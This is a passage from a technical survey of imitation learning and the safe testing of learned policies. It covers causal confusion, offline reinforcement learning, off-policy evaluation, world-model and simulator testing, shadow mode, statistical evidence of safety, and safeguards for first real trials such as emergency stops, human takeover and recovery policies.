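A policy can also learn to predict the expert's actions from something that doesn't cause them, which researchers call *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking well in the recordings, so a policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't start braking. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead instead, and it drives well.

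One sign that learning from recordings has gone wrong is that extra information improves a policy's predictions on the recordings but worsens its performance when it acts. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the driving scenes of a video game, that compared a policy given the car's recent positions with one that lacked them.

| Policy | Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | Interventions | Collisions |
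|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent positions | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the policy's input in several simple control tasks and Atari games.

A policy may learn to repeat the previous action because actions change slowly. If a driver starts or stops braking six times in a minute and the policy makes ten decisions a second, repeating the last action is right on 594 of 600 steps, or 99%, but wrong every time the driver starts or stops braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In the related inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays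 stopped.

De Haan and colleagues correct causal confusion by testing which input features might cause the expert's actions. With ten features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of causes. The researchers train one network that can use any of these sets and ignore the other features. They then either run the network with different sets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert about the situations where its actions differ most between sets. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger.

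Running 1,024 versions of a possibly confused driver on a real street would be dangerous. Editing the recordings is safer where possible. For example, someone could show a driver the same street scene with the brake light on and off, and the driver's answer wouldn't change.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find misleading features by varying how each run starts, without asking the expert or measuring rewards (*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*). Under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that affects the expert's choices. They demonstrated it only on CartPole and Reacher. The remedy in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* works entirely offline but deals only with copying the previous action.

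According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a repair for one type of causal confusion works on another, except for repeatedly consulting the expert, which is burdensome. The paper also lists more recent cases, including general robot policies that link actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. More data may not help. In one design the paper analyses, copying the input solves the training problem exactly, so training would favour copying even with unlimited recordings. Latent actions that encode background motion are a similar fault, but they arise earlier, while the system is inferring what the expert did.

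### Information that only the expert had

Sometimes the cause of the expert's choice isn't in the recording. A driver may pull over because she hears a siren, while the dashcam records no sound. The learner then sees her pull over in one recording and drive on in another, though the street looks equally empty in both. A learner trained by behaviour cloning may pull over at random, or learn an accidental cue such as the time of day. In patient records, a missing cause can make a good treatment look harmful.

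More demonstrations won't fix errors caused by missing information. Two signs of this problem are that the error on unseen recordings stops falling as the data set grows, and that experts seem to disagree in situations that look identical to the learner. In *To Distill or Decide?*, behaviour cloning was competitive on easier tasks, such as a simulated walker, but did poorly on harder ones, such as a humanoid and a dog.

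Developers can record more of what the expert perceives, such as sound or the force on a surgical instrument, or they can limit the expert to the information the learner will have. For example, a person who steers a robot using only the robot's camera can't react to anything outside its view. The demonstrations may be clumsier, but the learner will have the information the expert was reacting to.

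Adding inputs to supply missing information conflicts with the fix for causal confusion, which is often to remove inputs. For example, a driving policy needs the car's speed, which it can estimate from the car's recent positions, but it can also use those positions to infer the driver's last action. Adding such inputs usually lowers the error on recordings whether they supply missing information or cause causal confusion, so that error can't be used to decide whether to include them.

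### Movements the learner cannot make

The expert and the learner may have different bodies. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that one robot arm may be unable to reach a position that another reaches easily. The difference can be dangerous even when the learner can make all the expert's movements. A lorry that learned from car drivers might follow other vehicles too closely, because a loaded lorry needs more distance to stop than a car does.

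Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, studied people who demonstrate a task with a gripper attached to their hand. People often move faster than the robot can. The method, called FABCO, checks each movement in three steps:

1. An inverse dynamics model infers which robot command would produce the demonstrated movement.
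2. A forward model predicts where that command would actually take the robot.
3. The method compares the prediction with the demonstration. For each component of position and angle, the score is exp(−d/σ), where d is the difference between the two and σ sets how strict the test is.

If σ is 1 cm, an exact match scores 1, an error of 1 cm scores 0.37 and an error of 2 cm scores 0.14. The overall score averages three position components and three angle components.

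The handle vibrates when the person moves too fast or outside the robot's range, and a coloured display afterwards shows which parts of the movement the robot couldn't follow. Training also gives less weight to the parts with low scores. In experiments with 15 people and two tasks, policies performed more than 3.2 times as well as those trained without this feedback.

The feedback helps only when a demonstrator can try again, so it can't improve existing recordings. Developers can only discard recorded movements the robot can't make, or give them less weight, which leaves less data and perhaps none for the hardest part of the task. Both models must also be trained on the robot's own movements, which Takahashi and colleagues collected by having it follow random paths within its workspace. The score measures only whether the robot can make the movement, not how hard it presses.

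### Doing better than the expert

A cloned policy can sometimes do slightly better than the experts it learned from by leaving out their occasional slips, but copying provides no general way to discover a better method than theirs. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this limits all AI that learns mainly from human data. New theorems and technologies lie outside what people already know, so human data doesn't contain them. Human data also includes people's mistakes. A system that learned from experts 1,000 years ago might explain physics in religious terms, and more text from the same period wouldn't correct it.

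Silver and Sutton want systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate, instead of an expert's opinion. If an expert judges each action in advance, the system can't learn that one the expert dislikes would have worked.

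The argument about the limits of copying is strong, but AlphaProof could fail without causing harm. If a car made 100 million attempts at a task, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing harm, we would expect ten harmful events. Silver and Sutton suggest that systems could plan with world models. They also acknowledge that earlier systems that learned by trial and error did not move from simulators to open-ended real tasks.

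Offline reinforcement learning is a partial alternative to behaviour cloning. It can improve on the recorded behaviour without new trials, provided the recordings include rewards. For example, if one driver handles a junction well but the next roundabout badly, and another does the opposite, offline reinforcement learning can combine the good halves, whereas behaviour cloning would copy both drivers' faults as well.

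The main danger is that a rare action may look good by luck. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a cautious method that lowers an action's estimated value more when the data contain fewer examples of it. Suppose the penalty is 1/√n for an action with n examples. A treatment with an average result of 0.7 over 400 patients then scores 0.65, while one with an average of 0.9 over four patients scores 0.4. The method chooses the first, although the second might be better.

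Kumar and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used cautious offline method, on three simulated robot tasks. All the data sets for a task were the same size. The noisy data came from failed attempts by a less reliable version of the expert.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
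| Open and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

CQL learned more from the failed attempts than from the expert's successes, because the failures covered more situations and the rewards identified which actions had worked. This supports keeping recordings of mistakes, but only if the learning method can distinguish them from successes. Without tuning, CQL did no better overall than cloning, although the tuning needed no further interaction. Cloning still did better than tuned CQL on some other tasks, including learning to open a door from human demonstrations.

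If the data come from a perfect expert and nothing more is known about the task, Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can guarantee a better result than cloning, because none has any information about situations outside the data. *Reinforcement Learning* identifies these unfamiliar situations as the main bottleneck for current offline methods. The archive must also contain the better choices, though no single expert needs to have made all of them. To use dashcam footage, developers would have to infer the driver's actions and score events such as collisions and hard braking.

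Even with near-expert data, offline reinforcement learning can do better than imitation if only a few moments in a task are critical. A robot can approach a cup in many ways and needs precision only when it closes its gripper, so rewards help it find good enough actions during the rest of the movement. This advantage disappears in a task like walking along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal.

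## Testing a policy before it acts

Developers can learn a lot about a policy before it controls a real system. They can check its predictions against recordings, use old logs to estimate how well it would have done, let it act in a simulator, and finally run it in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs while a human stays in charge. Each test is closer to real operation than the one before, but even shadow mode can miss serious faults.

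### Prediction error on recordings

The easiest test uses *held-out* recordings, which the developers kept out of training. The policy predicts the expert's action in each situation, and the developers average its errors. They should hold out whole drives instead of single frames, because frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical.

A high prediction error on the recordings is a good reason to stop, but a low one is weak evidence that the policy can drive. *VISTA 2.0* (2021), which presents a driving simulator, points out that this test covers only situations close to the human's path and ignores how errors accumulate. In that study, ordinary imitation had a lower prediction error than a rival method but crashed more often in the simulator.

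Average error also hides rare mistakes. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared two models with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its drives, and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. *PLOP* (2020) points out that a model that ignored traffic lights entirely would be penalized only in the few frames where the car should start to brake. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), where turns made up 5–6% of the data, longer training roughly halved the error on held-out data but raised a turn-detection score only from 0.78 to 0.82.

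Developers can improve the test by reporting errors separately for turns and braking. They can also calculate the path the car would follow under the predicted controls. Steering errors that are always to the left take the car off the road, while errors of the same size in alternating directions largely cancel out. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) found that errors in this path generally predicted driving success better than errors in the individual controls.

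Even tests that score whole paths can give a misleading ranking. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several driving systems on NAVSIM, which scores a planned path without letting the car follow it, and on AlpaSim, a simulator in which the system drives. DrivoR had the best NAVSIM score, 93.7 out of 100, but scored only 0.35 out of 1 in AlpaSim. Their own system scored 88.5 and 0.91. The comparison is partly unfair because their system had trained in AlpaSim and DrivoR had not. Comparing versions of their own system avoids this problem. The version with longer offline training had the lowest prediction error in its group but added the most failures for which the car was at fault.

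### Estimating results from old logs

Prediction error measures how closely a policy agrees with the expert, not whether its choices would lead to good results. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates those results from logs of someone else's decisions. Its basic method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to logged episodes whose actions the new policy would probably have taken.

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 50 of 100 similar patients, chosen at random, and 30 of those 50 recovered. The new policy always gives drug A, so it is twice as likely as the doctors to choose it. Each patient who received A therefore gets a weight of 2, and everyone else gets 0. The estimated recovery rate is 2 × 30 / 100 = 60%, the same as the rate among the 50 patients who received A.

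When an episode contains several decisions, its weight W is the product of the ratios at every step:

W = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

Here π_old(a|s) is the probability that the people in the logs took action a in state s, and π_new(a|s) is the new policy's probability of doing so. The estimate is the average, over all logged episodes, of W times the episode's total reward. It is correct on average if the probabilities are right and the logs include every action the new policy might take.

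But products of many ratios vary enormously. If each patient needs 20 decisions and the ratio is 2 at each matching step, an episode that matches at every step has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Only about one episode in a million does, and the rest have a weight of zero. With 10,000 logged patients, there is a 99% chance that none matches and the estimated recovery rate is zero. If one matches and that patient recovered, the estimate is about 10,500%. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches 20 steps in two seconds of driving.

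Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but it introduces some bias, and a single patient can still determine the estimate. It is more reliable to evaluate only policies that stay close to existing practice. If the ratio at each step is at most 1.1, the largest possible weight after 20 steps is about 6.7. This restriction still allows slight adjustments to a treatment to be evaluated, but not policies that treat patients very differently.

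The probabilities can also be wrong. Doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each drug, so analysts have to estimate it. Their estimates will be wrong if the records leave out something that influenced the choice, such as how frail a patient looked.

With state-only recordings, an inverse dynamics model must supply the formula's actions, and its errors also compound over an episode. If it labels 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps right in only 36% of episodes. In the example above, one wrong label can change a weight from over a million to zero.

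### Driving in a simulator

In a simulator, the policy has to respond to the results of its own actions. AlpaSim reconstructs real streets from recordings and generates the view from positions the original car never occupied. A policy that drifts out of its lane gets images of the road from its new position, which no held-out recording would show.

In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the other road users replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. If the policy stopped the car at the right time but set off later than the human driver had, a replayed vehicle could hit it from behind. Replay can also make driving look safer than it is, because a replayed cyclist never swerves when a car passes too close, as a real one might.

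A simulator can test the whole system, including any hand-written rules around the policy. Gao and colleagues used a rule to limit the car's speed according to the vehicle ahead. Without it, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433. Testing the policy's predictions alone would not have shown how much safety depended on this rule.

### World models as tests

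Some situations, such as a robot handling cloth or food, are hard to build in an ordinary simulator. A learned world model can generate them as video instead. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image. At the end, a person or another AI model judges whether the robot succeeded.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to test robot policies before they act. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

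The researchers also searched for dangerous behaviour by editing hazards into the starting image. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors on it. When they recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is a valuable use of a world model, because nobody had to put a hand near the robot to find the fault. But a few confirmed examples don't show how many dangers the search missed. The generated videos lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

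Other studies report the correlation between predicted and real success rates, which is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. *ProWorld* (2026) tested its own world model and two others, and *PlayWorld* (2026) tested a model trained on a robot's unsupervised play. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gave its model, HF-WM, each policy's sequence of actions instead of letting the policy respond to the generated images. This tests the model's predictions well but reveals less about how a policy would react to its own mistakes.

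| Study | World model | Real comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Adapted Veo 2 | One policy in several kinds of altered scene | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | PlayWorld | 20 real trials per policy | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | HF-WM | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
| *ProWorld* | ProWorld | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
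| *ProWorld* | Cosmos 3 Nano | The same 12 | 0.67 |
| *ProWorld* | Ctrl-World | The same 12 | 0.33 |

A high correlation makes a world model useful for choosing between policies, but its success rates can still be wrong. The line that best fits ProWorld's results is:

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

A policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would have a predicted success rate of about 19%. Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, the prediction would have been 26%, even though the correlation was already 0.93.

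This optimism about weak policies is fairly common. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models generated successful endings after failed grasps. Its own method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator instead of real robots. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tended to make tasks easier than they were in reality. Some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) even ranked two robot policies in the wrong order.

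Realistic images do not guarantee accuracy. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) joined 324,000 short generated video segments into longer episodes for people to score. Because each segment was the starting point for the next, small errors accumulated and could change the apparent outcome. Some automatic quality measures were misleading. For example, a video in which nothing moves scores well on background stability, even though it shows nothing the policy does.

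These comparisons mostly concern task success, which is much more common than serious harm. A world model accurate to within five percentage points can't distinguish a policy that injures someone once in 1,000 attempts from one that never does. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for such models, warns that good results in a simulator and realistic images "do not justify unsupervised deployment".

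### Asking people about imagined episodes

A world model can also help a system learn which situations are unsafe before it encounters them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST, which works like this:

1. It trains a world model on existing data.
2. It uses the world model to create imagined episodes that should be informative.
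3. A person labels each step of these episodes as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. It trains a reward model to predict the labels, then returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. The agent plans its real actions using the world model and the reward model.

In step 2, ReQueST searches for four kinds of episode: those for which several copies of the reward model predict different rewards, those unlike anything the person has labelled, those with the highest predicted reward, and those with the lowest. The high-reward episodes can reveal bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good, and the low-reward episodes supply examples of danger. To find each kind, ReQueST searches for an episode τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures the quality sought and p(τ) is the episode's probability under the world model. A larger λ makes the episodes more realistic but may exclude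 unusual dangers.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. During training it started in the corner opposite a trap, so it almost never reached the trap through ordinary practice. ReQueST could simulate the agent inside the trap and have a person label those states. The resulting reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one when it started near the trap. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

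These experiments used simulated people whose answers were always correct. The world models also learned from random exploration, which could visit unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe expert demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in a simulated 3D arena in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena carefully and 10 hours judging imagined episodes. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 even in its best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary learner collected all three.

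Removing the recordings with falls made no significant difference to the agent's safety, which is encouraging when the only recordings available are of careful experts. But the contractors had explored the arena widely instead of just collecting apples, and most expert archives cover a narrower range of behavior. The method also works best when danger is visible in advance, as with a cliff. It is less suited to a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, which goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

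*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that makes the imagined episodes quicker to produce. A person drives a car inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately making some dangerous mistakes, then compares pairs of clips and says whether each clip is safe. If only one clip is safe, the training label favours it with a weight of 1. If both are safe and the person prefers one, the weight is 0.75. The reward model therefore learns more strongly from safety judgements than from preferences about speed.

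In a car-racing game, DROPJ kept the car on the road better than the same method without safety reasons, but the car drove more slowly. Training in the world model involved no real steps on the grass, compared with about 50,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning. This count excludes the 600 recorded games used to build the world model, in which a person sometimes drove unsafely on purpose. DROPJ still performed well when 60% of the answers about harmless clips were wrong, but it failed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, so it depends on people who can reliably recognise danger.

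### Shadow mode

Shadow mode adds almost no danger because the policy only logs its choices. It tests the policy under conditions that a simulator may leave out, such as dirty cameras, delayed data and new roadworks. It also shows whether the policy can decide in time.

Developers then review the moments when the policy and the driver disagreed. At ten decisions a second, a policy that agrees with the driver 99.9% of the time still disagrees 36 times an hour. Many of these disagreements are harmless, as when the policy would have changed lanes a second later. Agreement can also be misleading, because the driver and the policy may both have missed a cyclist.

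The main weakness of testing a policy on recordings is that its actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose it would steer slightly too far left at every step. The human driver kept the car in the middle of the lane, so each new image shows a well-centred car and the test shows only a series of tiny errors. If the policy were in control, those errors would add up and the car would leave the lane.

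Shadow mode can even hide causal confusion. Suppose a policy has learned to brake when it sees the brake light on the dashboard. When the human brakes for a pedestrian, the light comes on and the policy immediately chooses to brake too, so the log shows almost perfect agreement. Once the policy is driving, no human brakes first to turn on the light, and the policy loses the signal it relied on to start braking.

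Similarly, in medicine, if the policy recommends a lower dose than the doctor gives, the hospital observes only how the patient responds to the doctor's dose. Developers can start a simulation from the moments where the two disagree and apply the policy's choice, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

### How much a harmless trial proves

The earlier formula for cumulative risk also gives the highest chance of harm per trial, p, that n independent harmless trials leave plausible at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% gives:

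p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 harmless trials, the limit is therefore about 1%. A policy that harmed one patient in 200 would still have a 22% chance of completing those trials without causing harm. If one of the 300 trials does cause harm, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 474 trials in total, with no further harm.

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of later use. Running 300 million trials in a simulator gives an upper bound on the rate of harm in that simulator, but it can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out.

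Testing many versions of a policy also weakens the evidence. If developers test 20 versions, each with a 1% risk of harm per trial, on average about one will complete 300 trials without harm by luck. They need a new set of trials to check the version they choose.

Measuring the rate of a very rare harm can take an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion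 miles.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers. Waymo's fleet can now gather far more evidence than a test programme can, but only because its cars are already on public roads. Each major change to the policy also makes the earlier miles less relevant.

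## Running the first real trials

A policy that passes every test can still have a fault that appears only when it controls the real machine. Developers can't rule this out, but they can limit how often the policy acts and how much damage a bad action can do.

### Limits to set in advance

The first trials should take place in conditions that the recordings cover well and where a mistake would do little harm. For the learning car, that might be a straight, dry street in daylight, closed to other traffic. The developers can then add one difficulty at a time, such as rain or parked cars, so that they have a good idea of the cause if something goes wrong.

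A speed limit gives people time to correct a mistake. Suppose a safety driver takes one second to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h the car travels about 28 metres before it stops, and at 10 km/h about 3 metres. A crash at 10 km/h also involves a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 50 km/h. The equivalent for a robot arm is a limit on force and on the size of each movement. Developers should enforce such limits in separate software or hardware that the policy can't override.

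Speed limits can cause distribution shift in a policy trained on recordings, because drivers in the archive rarely travel at 10 km/h on an open road. Good driving at 10 km/h is also only partial evidence that the policy will drive well at 30 km/h, so each increase needs its own trials.

The developers should decide before the first trial what will end the series. They might plan 200 trips and agree to stop after any contact with a person or object, or after the third takeover that prevented a collision. Without such a rule, they could easily dismiss each incident as bad luck. A short series can expose a bad policy but can't show that a policy is very safe. By the earlier formula, 200 trips without harm would still be compatible with a risk of harm of about 1.5% per trip.

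*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a procedure for training real robots. The operator completes the task in the first three to five episodes. After that, the robot explores within safety boundaries, and if it goes badly off course, the operator lets it continue until time runs out. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator completes the next one from start to finish. These rules are meant to speed up learning, since the robot sometimes learned more by exploring than from frequent help. If going off course could injure someone, the operator would have to step in at once, even if the robot learned less.

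### Emergency stops learned from recordings

State-only recordings can also help developers decide when to stop a trial. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used them to build an automatic emergency stop. It ends a trial when the system leaves the *support set*, which is the set of situations that experts visit in the recordings. The method has four steps:

1. Record an expert doing the task n times.
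2. For each state s, calculate h(s), the share of recordings in which the expert visits s at least once.
3. Remove the least visited states, as long as their shares add up to no more than an allowance ξ. The remaining states form the support set.
4. Train a policy by reinforcement learning, and end the trial with no further reward whenever the system leaves the support set.

Suppose a warehouse floor is divided into numbered squares, and two of them each appear in only 1 of 100 recordings. With an allowance of 0.02, the method removes those two squares and every square that appears in no recording.

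The learner then has fewer states to explore, but it may lose some that a good policy needs. Ainsworth and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let J be a policy's expected total reward over H steps, each worth at most 1. Then:

J(expert) − J(best policy under the emergency stop) ≤ ξH

With an allowance of 0.02 and 100 steps, the best policy loses at most 2 of 100 reward units relative to the expert.

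This follows from how the expert would do with the emergency stop switched on. The chance that the expert visits at least one removed state is at most the sum of the chances of visiting each one, which is at most ξ. A stopped run loses at most H units, so the expert's expected loss is at most ξH. The best policy under the same stop does at least as well as the expert.

This argument uses the expert's true visiting frequencies, and recordings provide only estimates. If ε is an added margin of error and |S| is the number of states, the bound becomes (ξ + ε)H. It holds with a probability of at least:

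1 − |S| exp(−2ε²n / |S|²)

For 50 states, an added error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, n must be about 3.5 million recorded episodes. Even then, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 7 units instead of 2. n is this large because the proof divides the error of 0.05 among the 50 states, which leaves 0.001 for each.

In practice, far fewer recordings than the formula requires can be enough. Ten expert runs produced a very good support set for FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a character slides on ice and has to avoid holes. However, that result is no reason to trust a small archive of recordings for a dangerous task.

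Ainsworth and colleagues mainly tested learning speed. When they removed half the states in FrozenLake, two standard algorithms learned much faster with little loss in final performance. They also tried the method on simulated bodies that move continuously, using a minimum and maximum for each measurement. Without the stop, a learner that had to balance a pendulum began by spinning it as fast as possible, and a running figure often flipped over and scooted along instead of running. The stop made learning faster and more reliable on both tasks, but none of these experiments measured harm.

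One weakness of the emergency stop is that it acts only after the system has left the support set, which is too late if the first state outside the set is one in which the car is touching a pedestrian. Developers could shrink the set by the distance the car needs to stop, and include speed in the state so that approaching a wall at 50 km/h counts as leaving the set.

Skilled experts can also make dangerous positions look safe. Surgeons may work within millimetres of an artery, so the support set will include those positions even though they are unsafe for a clumsy learner. Ending a real trial can be dangerous too, whereas a simulator just returns to the start. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash, and a drone that switches off its motors in flight will fall.

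### Human takeover

A person can take control and bring the system back to safety instead of ending the trial. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces this approach to DAgger. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, measured how much work takeover requires from the human operator. They trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. A policy cloned from 20 demonstrations per task succeeded in 54% of attempts. HiL-SERL, which combines reinforcement learning with human corrections, reached 81%, but the operator controlled the arm on 34.3% of training steps.

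UniIntervene takes over much of the operator's work. It predicts the result of the robot's next action and estimates how close that result is to success. If progress stalls over several steps, it finds a similar failure in its memory and steers the robot towards a good state that followed that failure. With UniIntervene, the operator controlled 14.6% of steps and the success rate rose to 88%.

That saves a lot of labour, but it does not measure safety. A robot can make steady progress towards its goal while moving towards someone's hand. A low takeover rate can also mean that the operator missed problems. *UniIntervene++* gives a similar intervention system more responsibility but keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

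People are also imperfect supervisors. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised three simulated tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. According to *GAINS* (2026), takeover signals are often late and inconsistent when a robot makes many decisions a second. At ten decisions a second, a one-second delay lets a faulty policy run for ten more steps. Takeover therefore works best at low speed and offers little protection against a sudden movement with a sharp instrument.

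### Asking for help

A system can also ask for help when it is uncertain, so that nobody has to notice the problem first. Mentee used its uncertainty to decide when to hand control to its mentor. More recent theory gives conditions under which such a method can work without asking for help endlessly.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one. This remains true when advice carries over between similar situations. They then add the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. Under this assumption, their algorithm brings the total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's over a long enough run,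 while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

The total matters because ordinary learning guarantees limit only the average loss per step, which can approach zero even as the agent keeps making mistakes. For example, an agent that crashes once in the first 100 steps, ten times in the first 10,000 and 100 times in the first million has a falling average but a growing number of crashes.

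But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, n, grows. In the later work by Plaut and colleagues, the bound on the extra risk over T steps is proportional to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For a million steps, this term is about 0.03 with one dimension, 0.1 with two and 0.53 with ten, where the bound guarantees very little.

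Another difficulty is that a policy trained on recordings has never practised asking for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this situation. The agent trains without access to an expert, then has to decide in altered environments when to act alone and when to hand over control.

### Learned recovery policies

If there is no time to ask a person, a second policy can take over. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push a fragile object past a wall, push another object around a moving obstacle, and kick a ball without losing it. For each task, operators recorded successful demonstrations, recoveries from near-failures, and demonstrations in which they deliberately steered the robot into failure. The recordings took 30 to 60 minutes in total.

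The method, called FARL, uses these recordings to train a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model that predicts failures. Before each action, the world model predicts the next few steps and adds up the chance of failure at each one, counting later steps slightly less. If the limit is 10% and the predicted chances are 0%, 2% and 10%, the total is roughly 12%, so the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy.

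Li and colleagues counted failures that would require a person to step in. Over 50 training episodes per task on the real arm, FARL had 73.1% fewer of these failures than the same kind of training without the safety components. In simulation, it reduced failed episodes by 43.6% on average. About 900 to 3,400 episodes per task still failed over a million steps, and each failure in the fragile-object task would mean a broken object.

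FARL also needs recordings of failure. Operators can stage some failures, such as knocking over a vase, but a surgeon cannot injure a patient to train a world model. For dangerous tasks, these examples would have to come from past accidents or simulation.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counted falls by simulated robots. A recovery policy takes over when the robot gets too far from a normal standing pose, and the region in which the learner may act grows during training. The method reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots compared with ordinary proximal policy optimisation. This comparison is based on already having a recovery policy. If developers had to train one by trial and error on a real robot, that training would also cause falls.

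On Ant, the four-legged figure, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions still ended in a fall, so SafeExplorer copies the policy's actions only when the recovery succeeded. To avoid giving the learner credit or blame for the recovery policy's actions, each update adjusts the learner only for the steps it controlled. Daneshmand and colleagues intend the recovery policy to stay active after training. Without it, the learner could end up in situations it had rarely handled alone.

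The table compares these approaches. The two additions to HiL-SERL reduced how often the operator had to take over.

| Approach | What triggers it | Main result | Harmful events counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned emergency stop | Leaving the support set | Faster learning in simulation | No |
| HiL-SERL | An operator's judgement | Operator controlled 34.3% of steps; 81% success | No |
| HiL-SERL with failure-aware learning | Predicted failure, or the operator | Operator controlled 24.6% of steps; 77% success | No |
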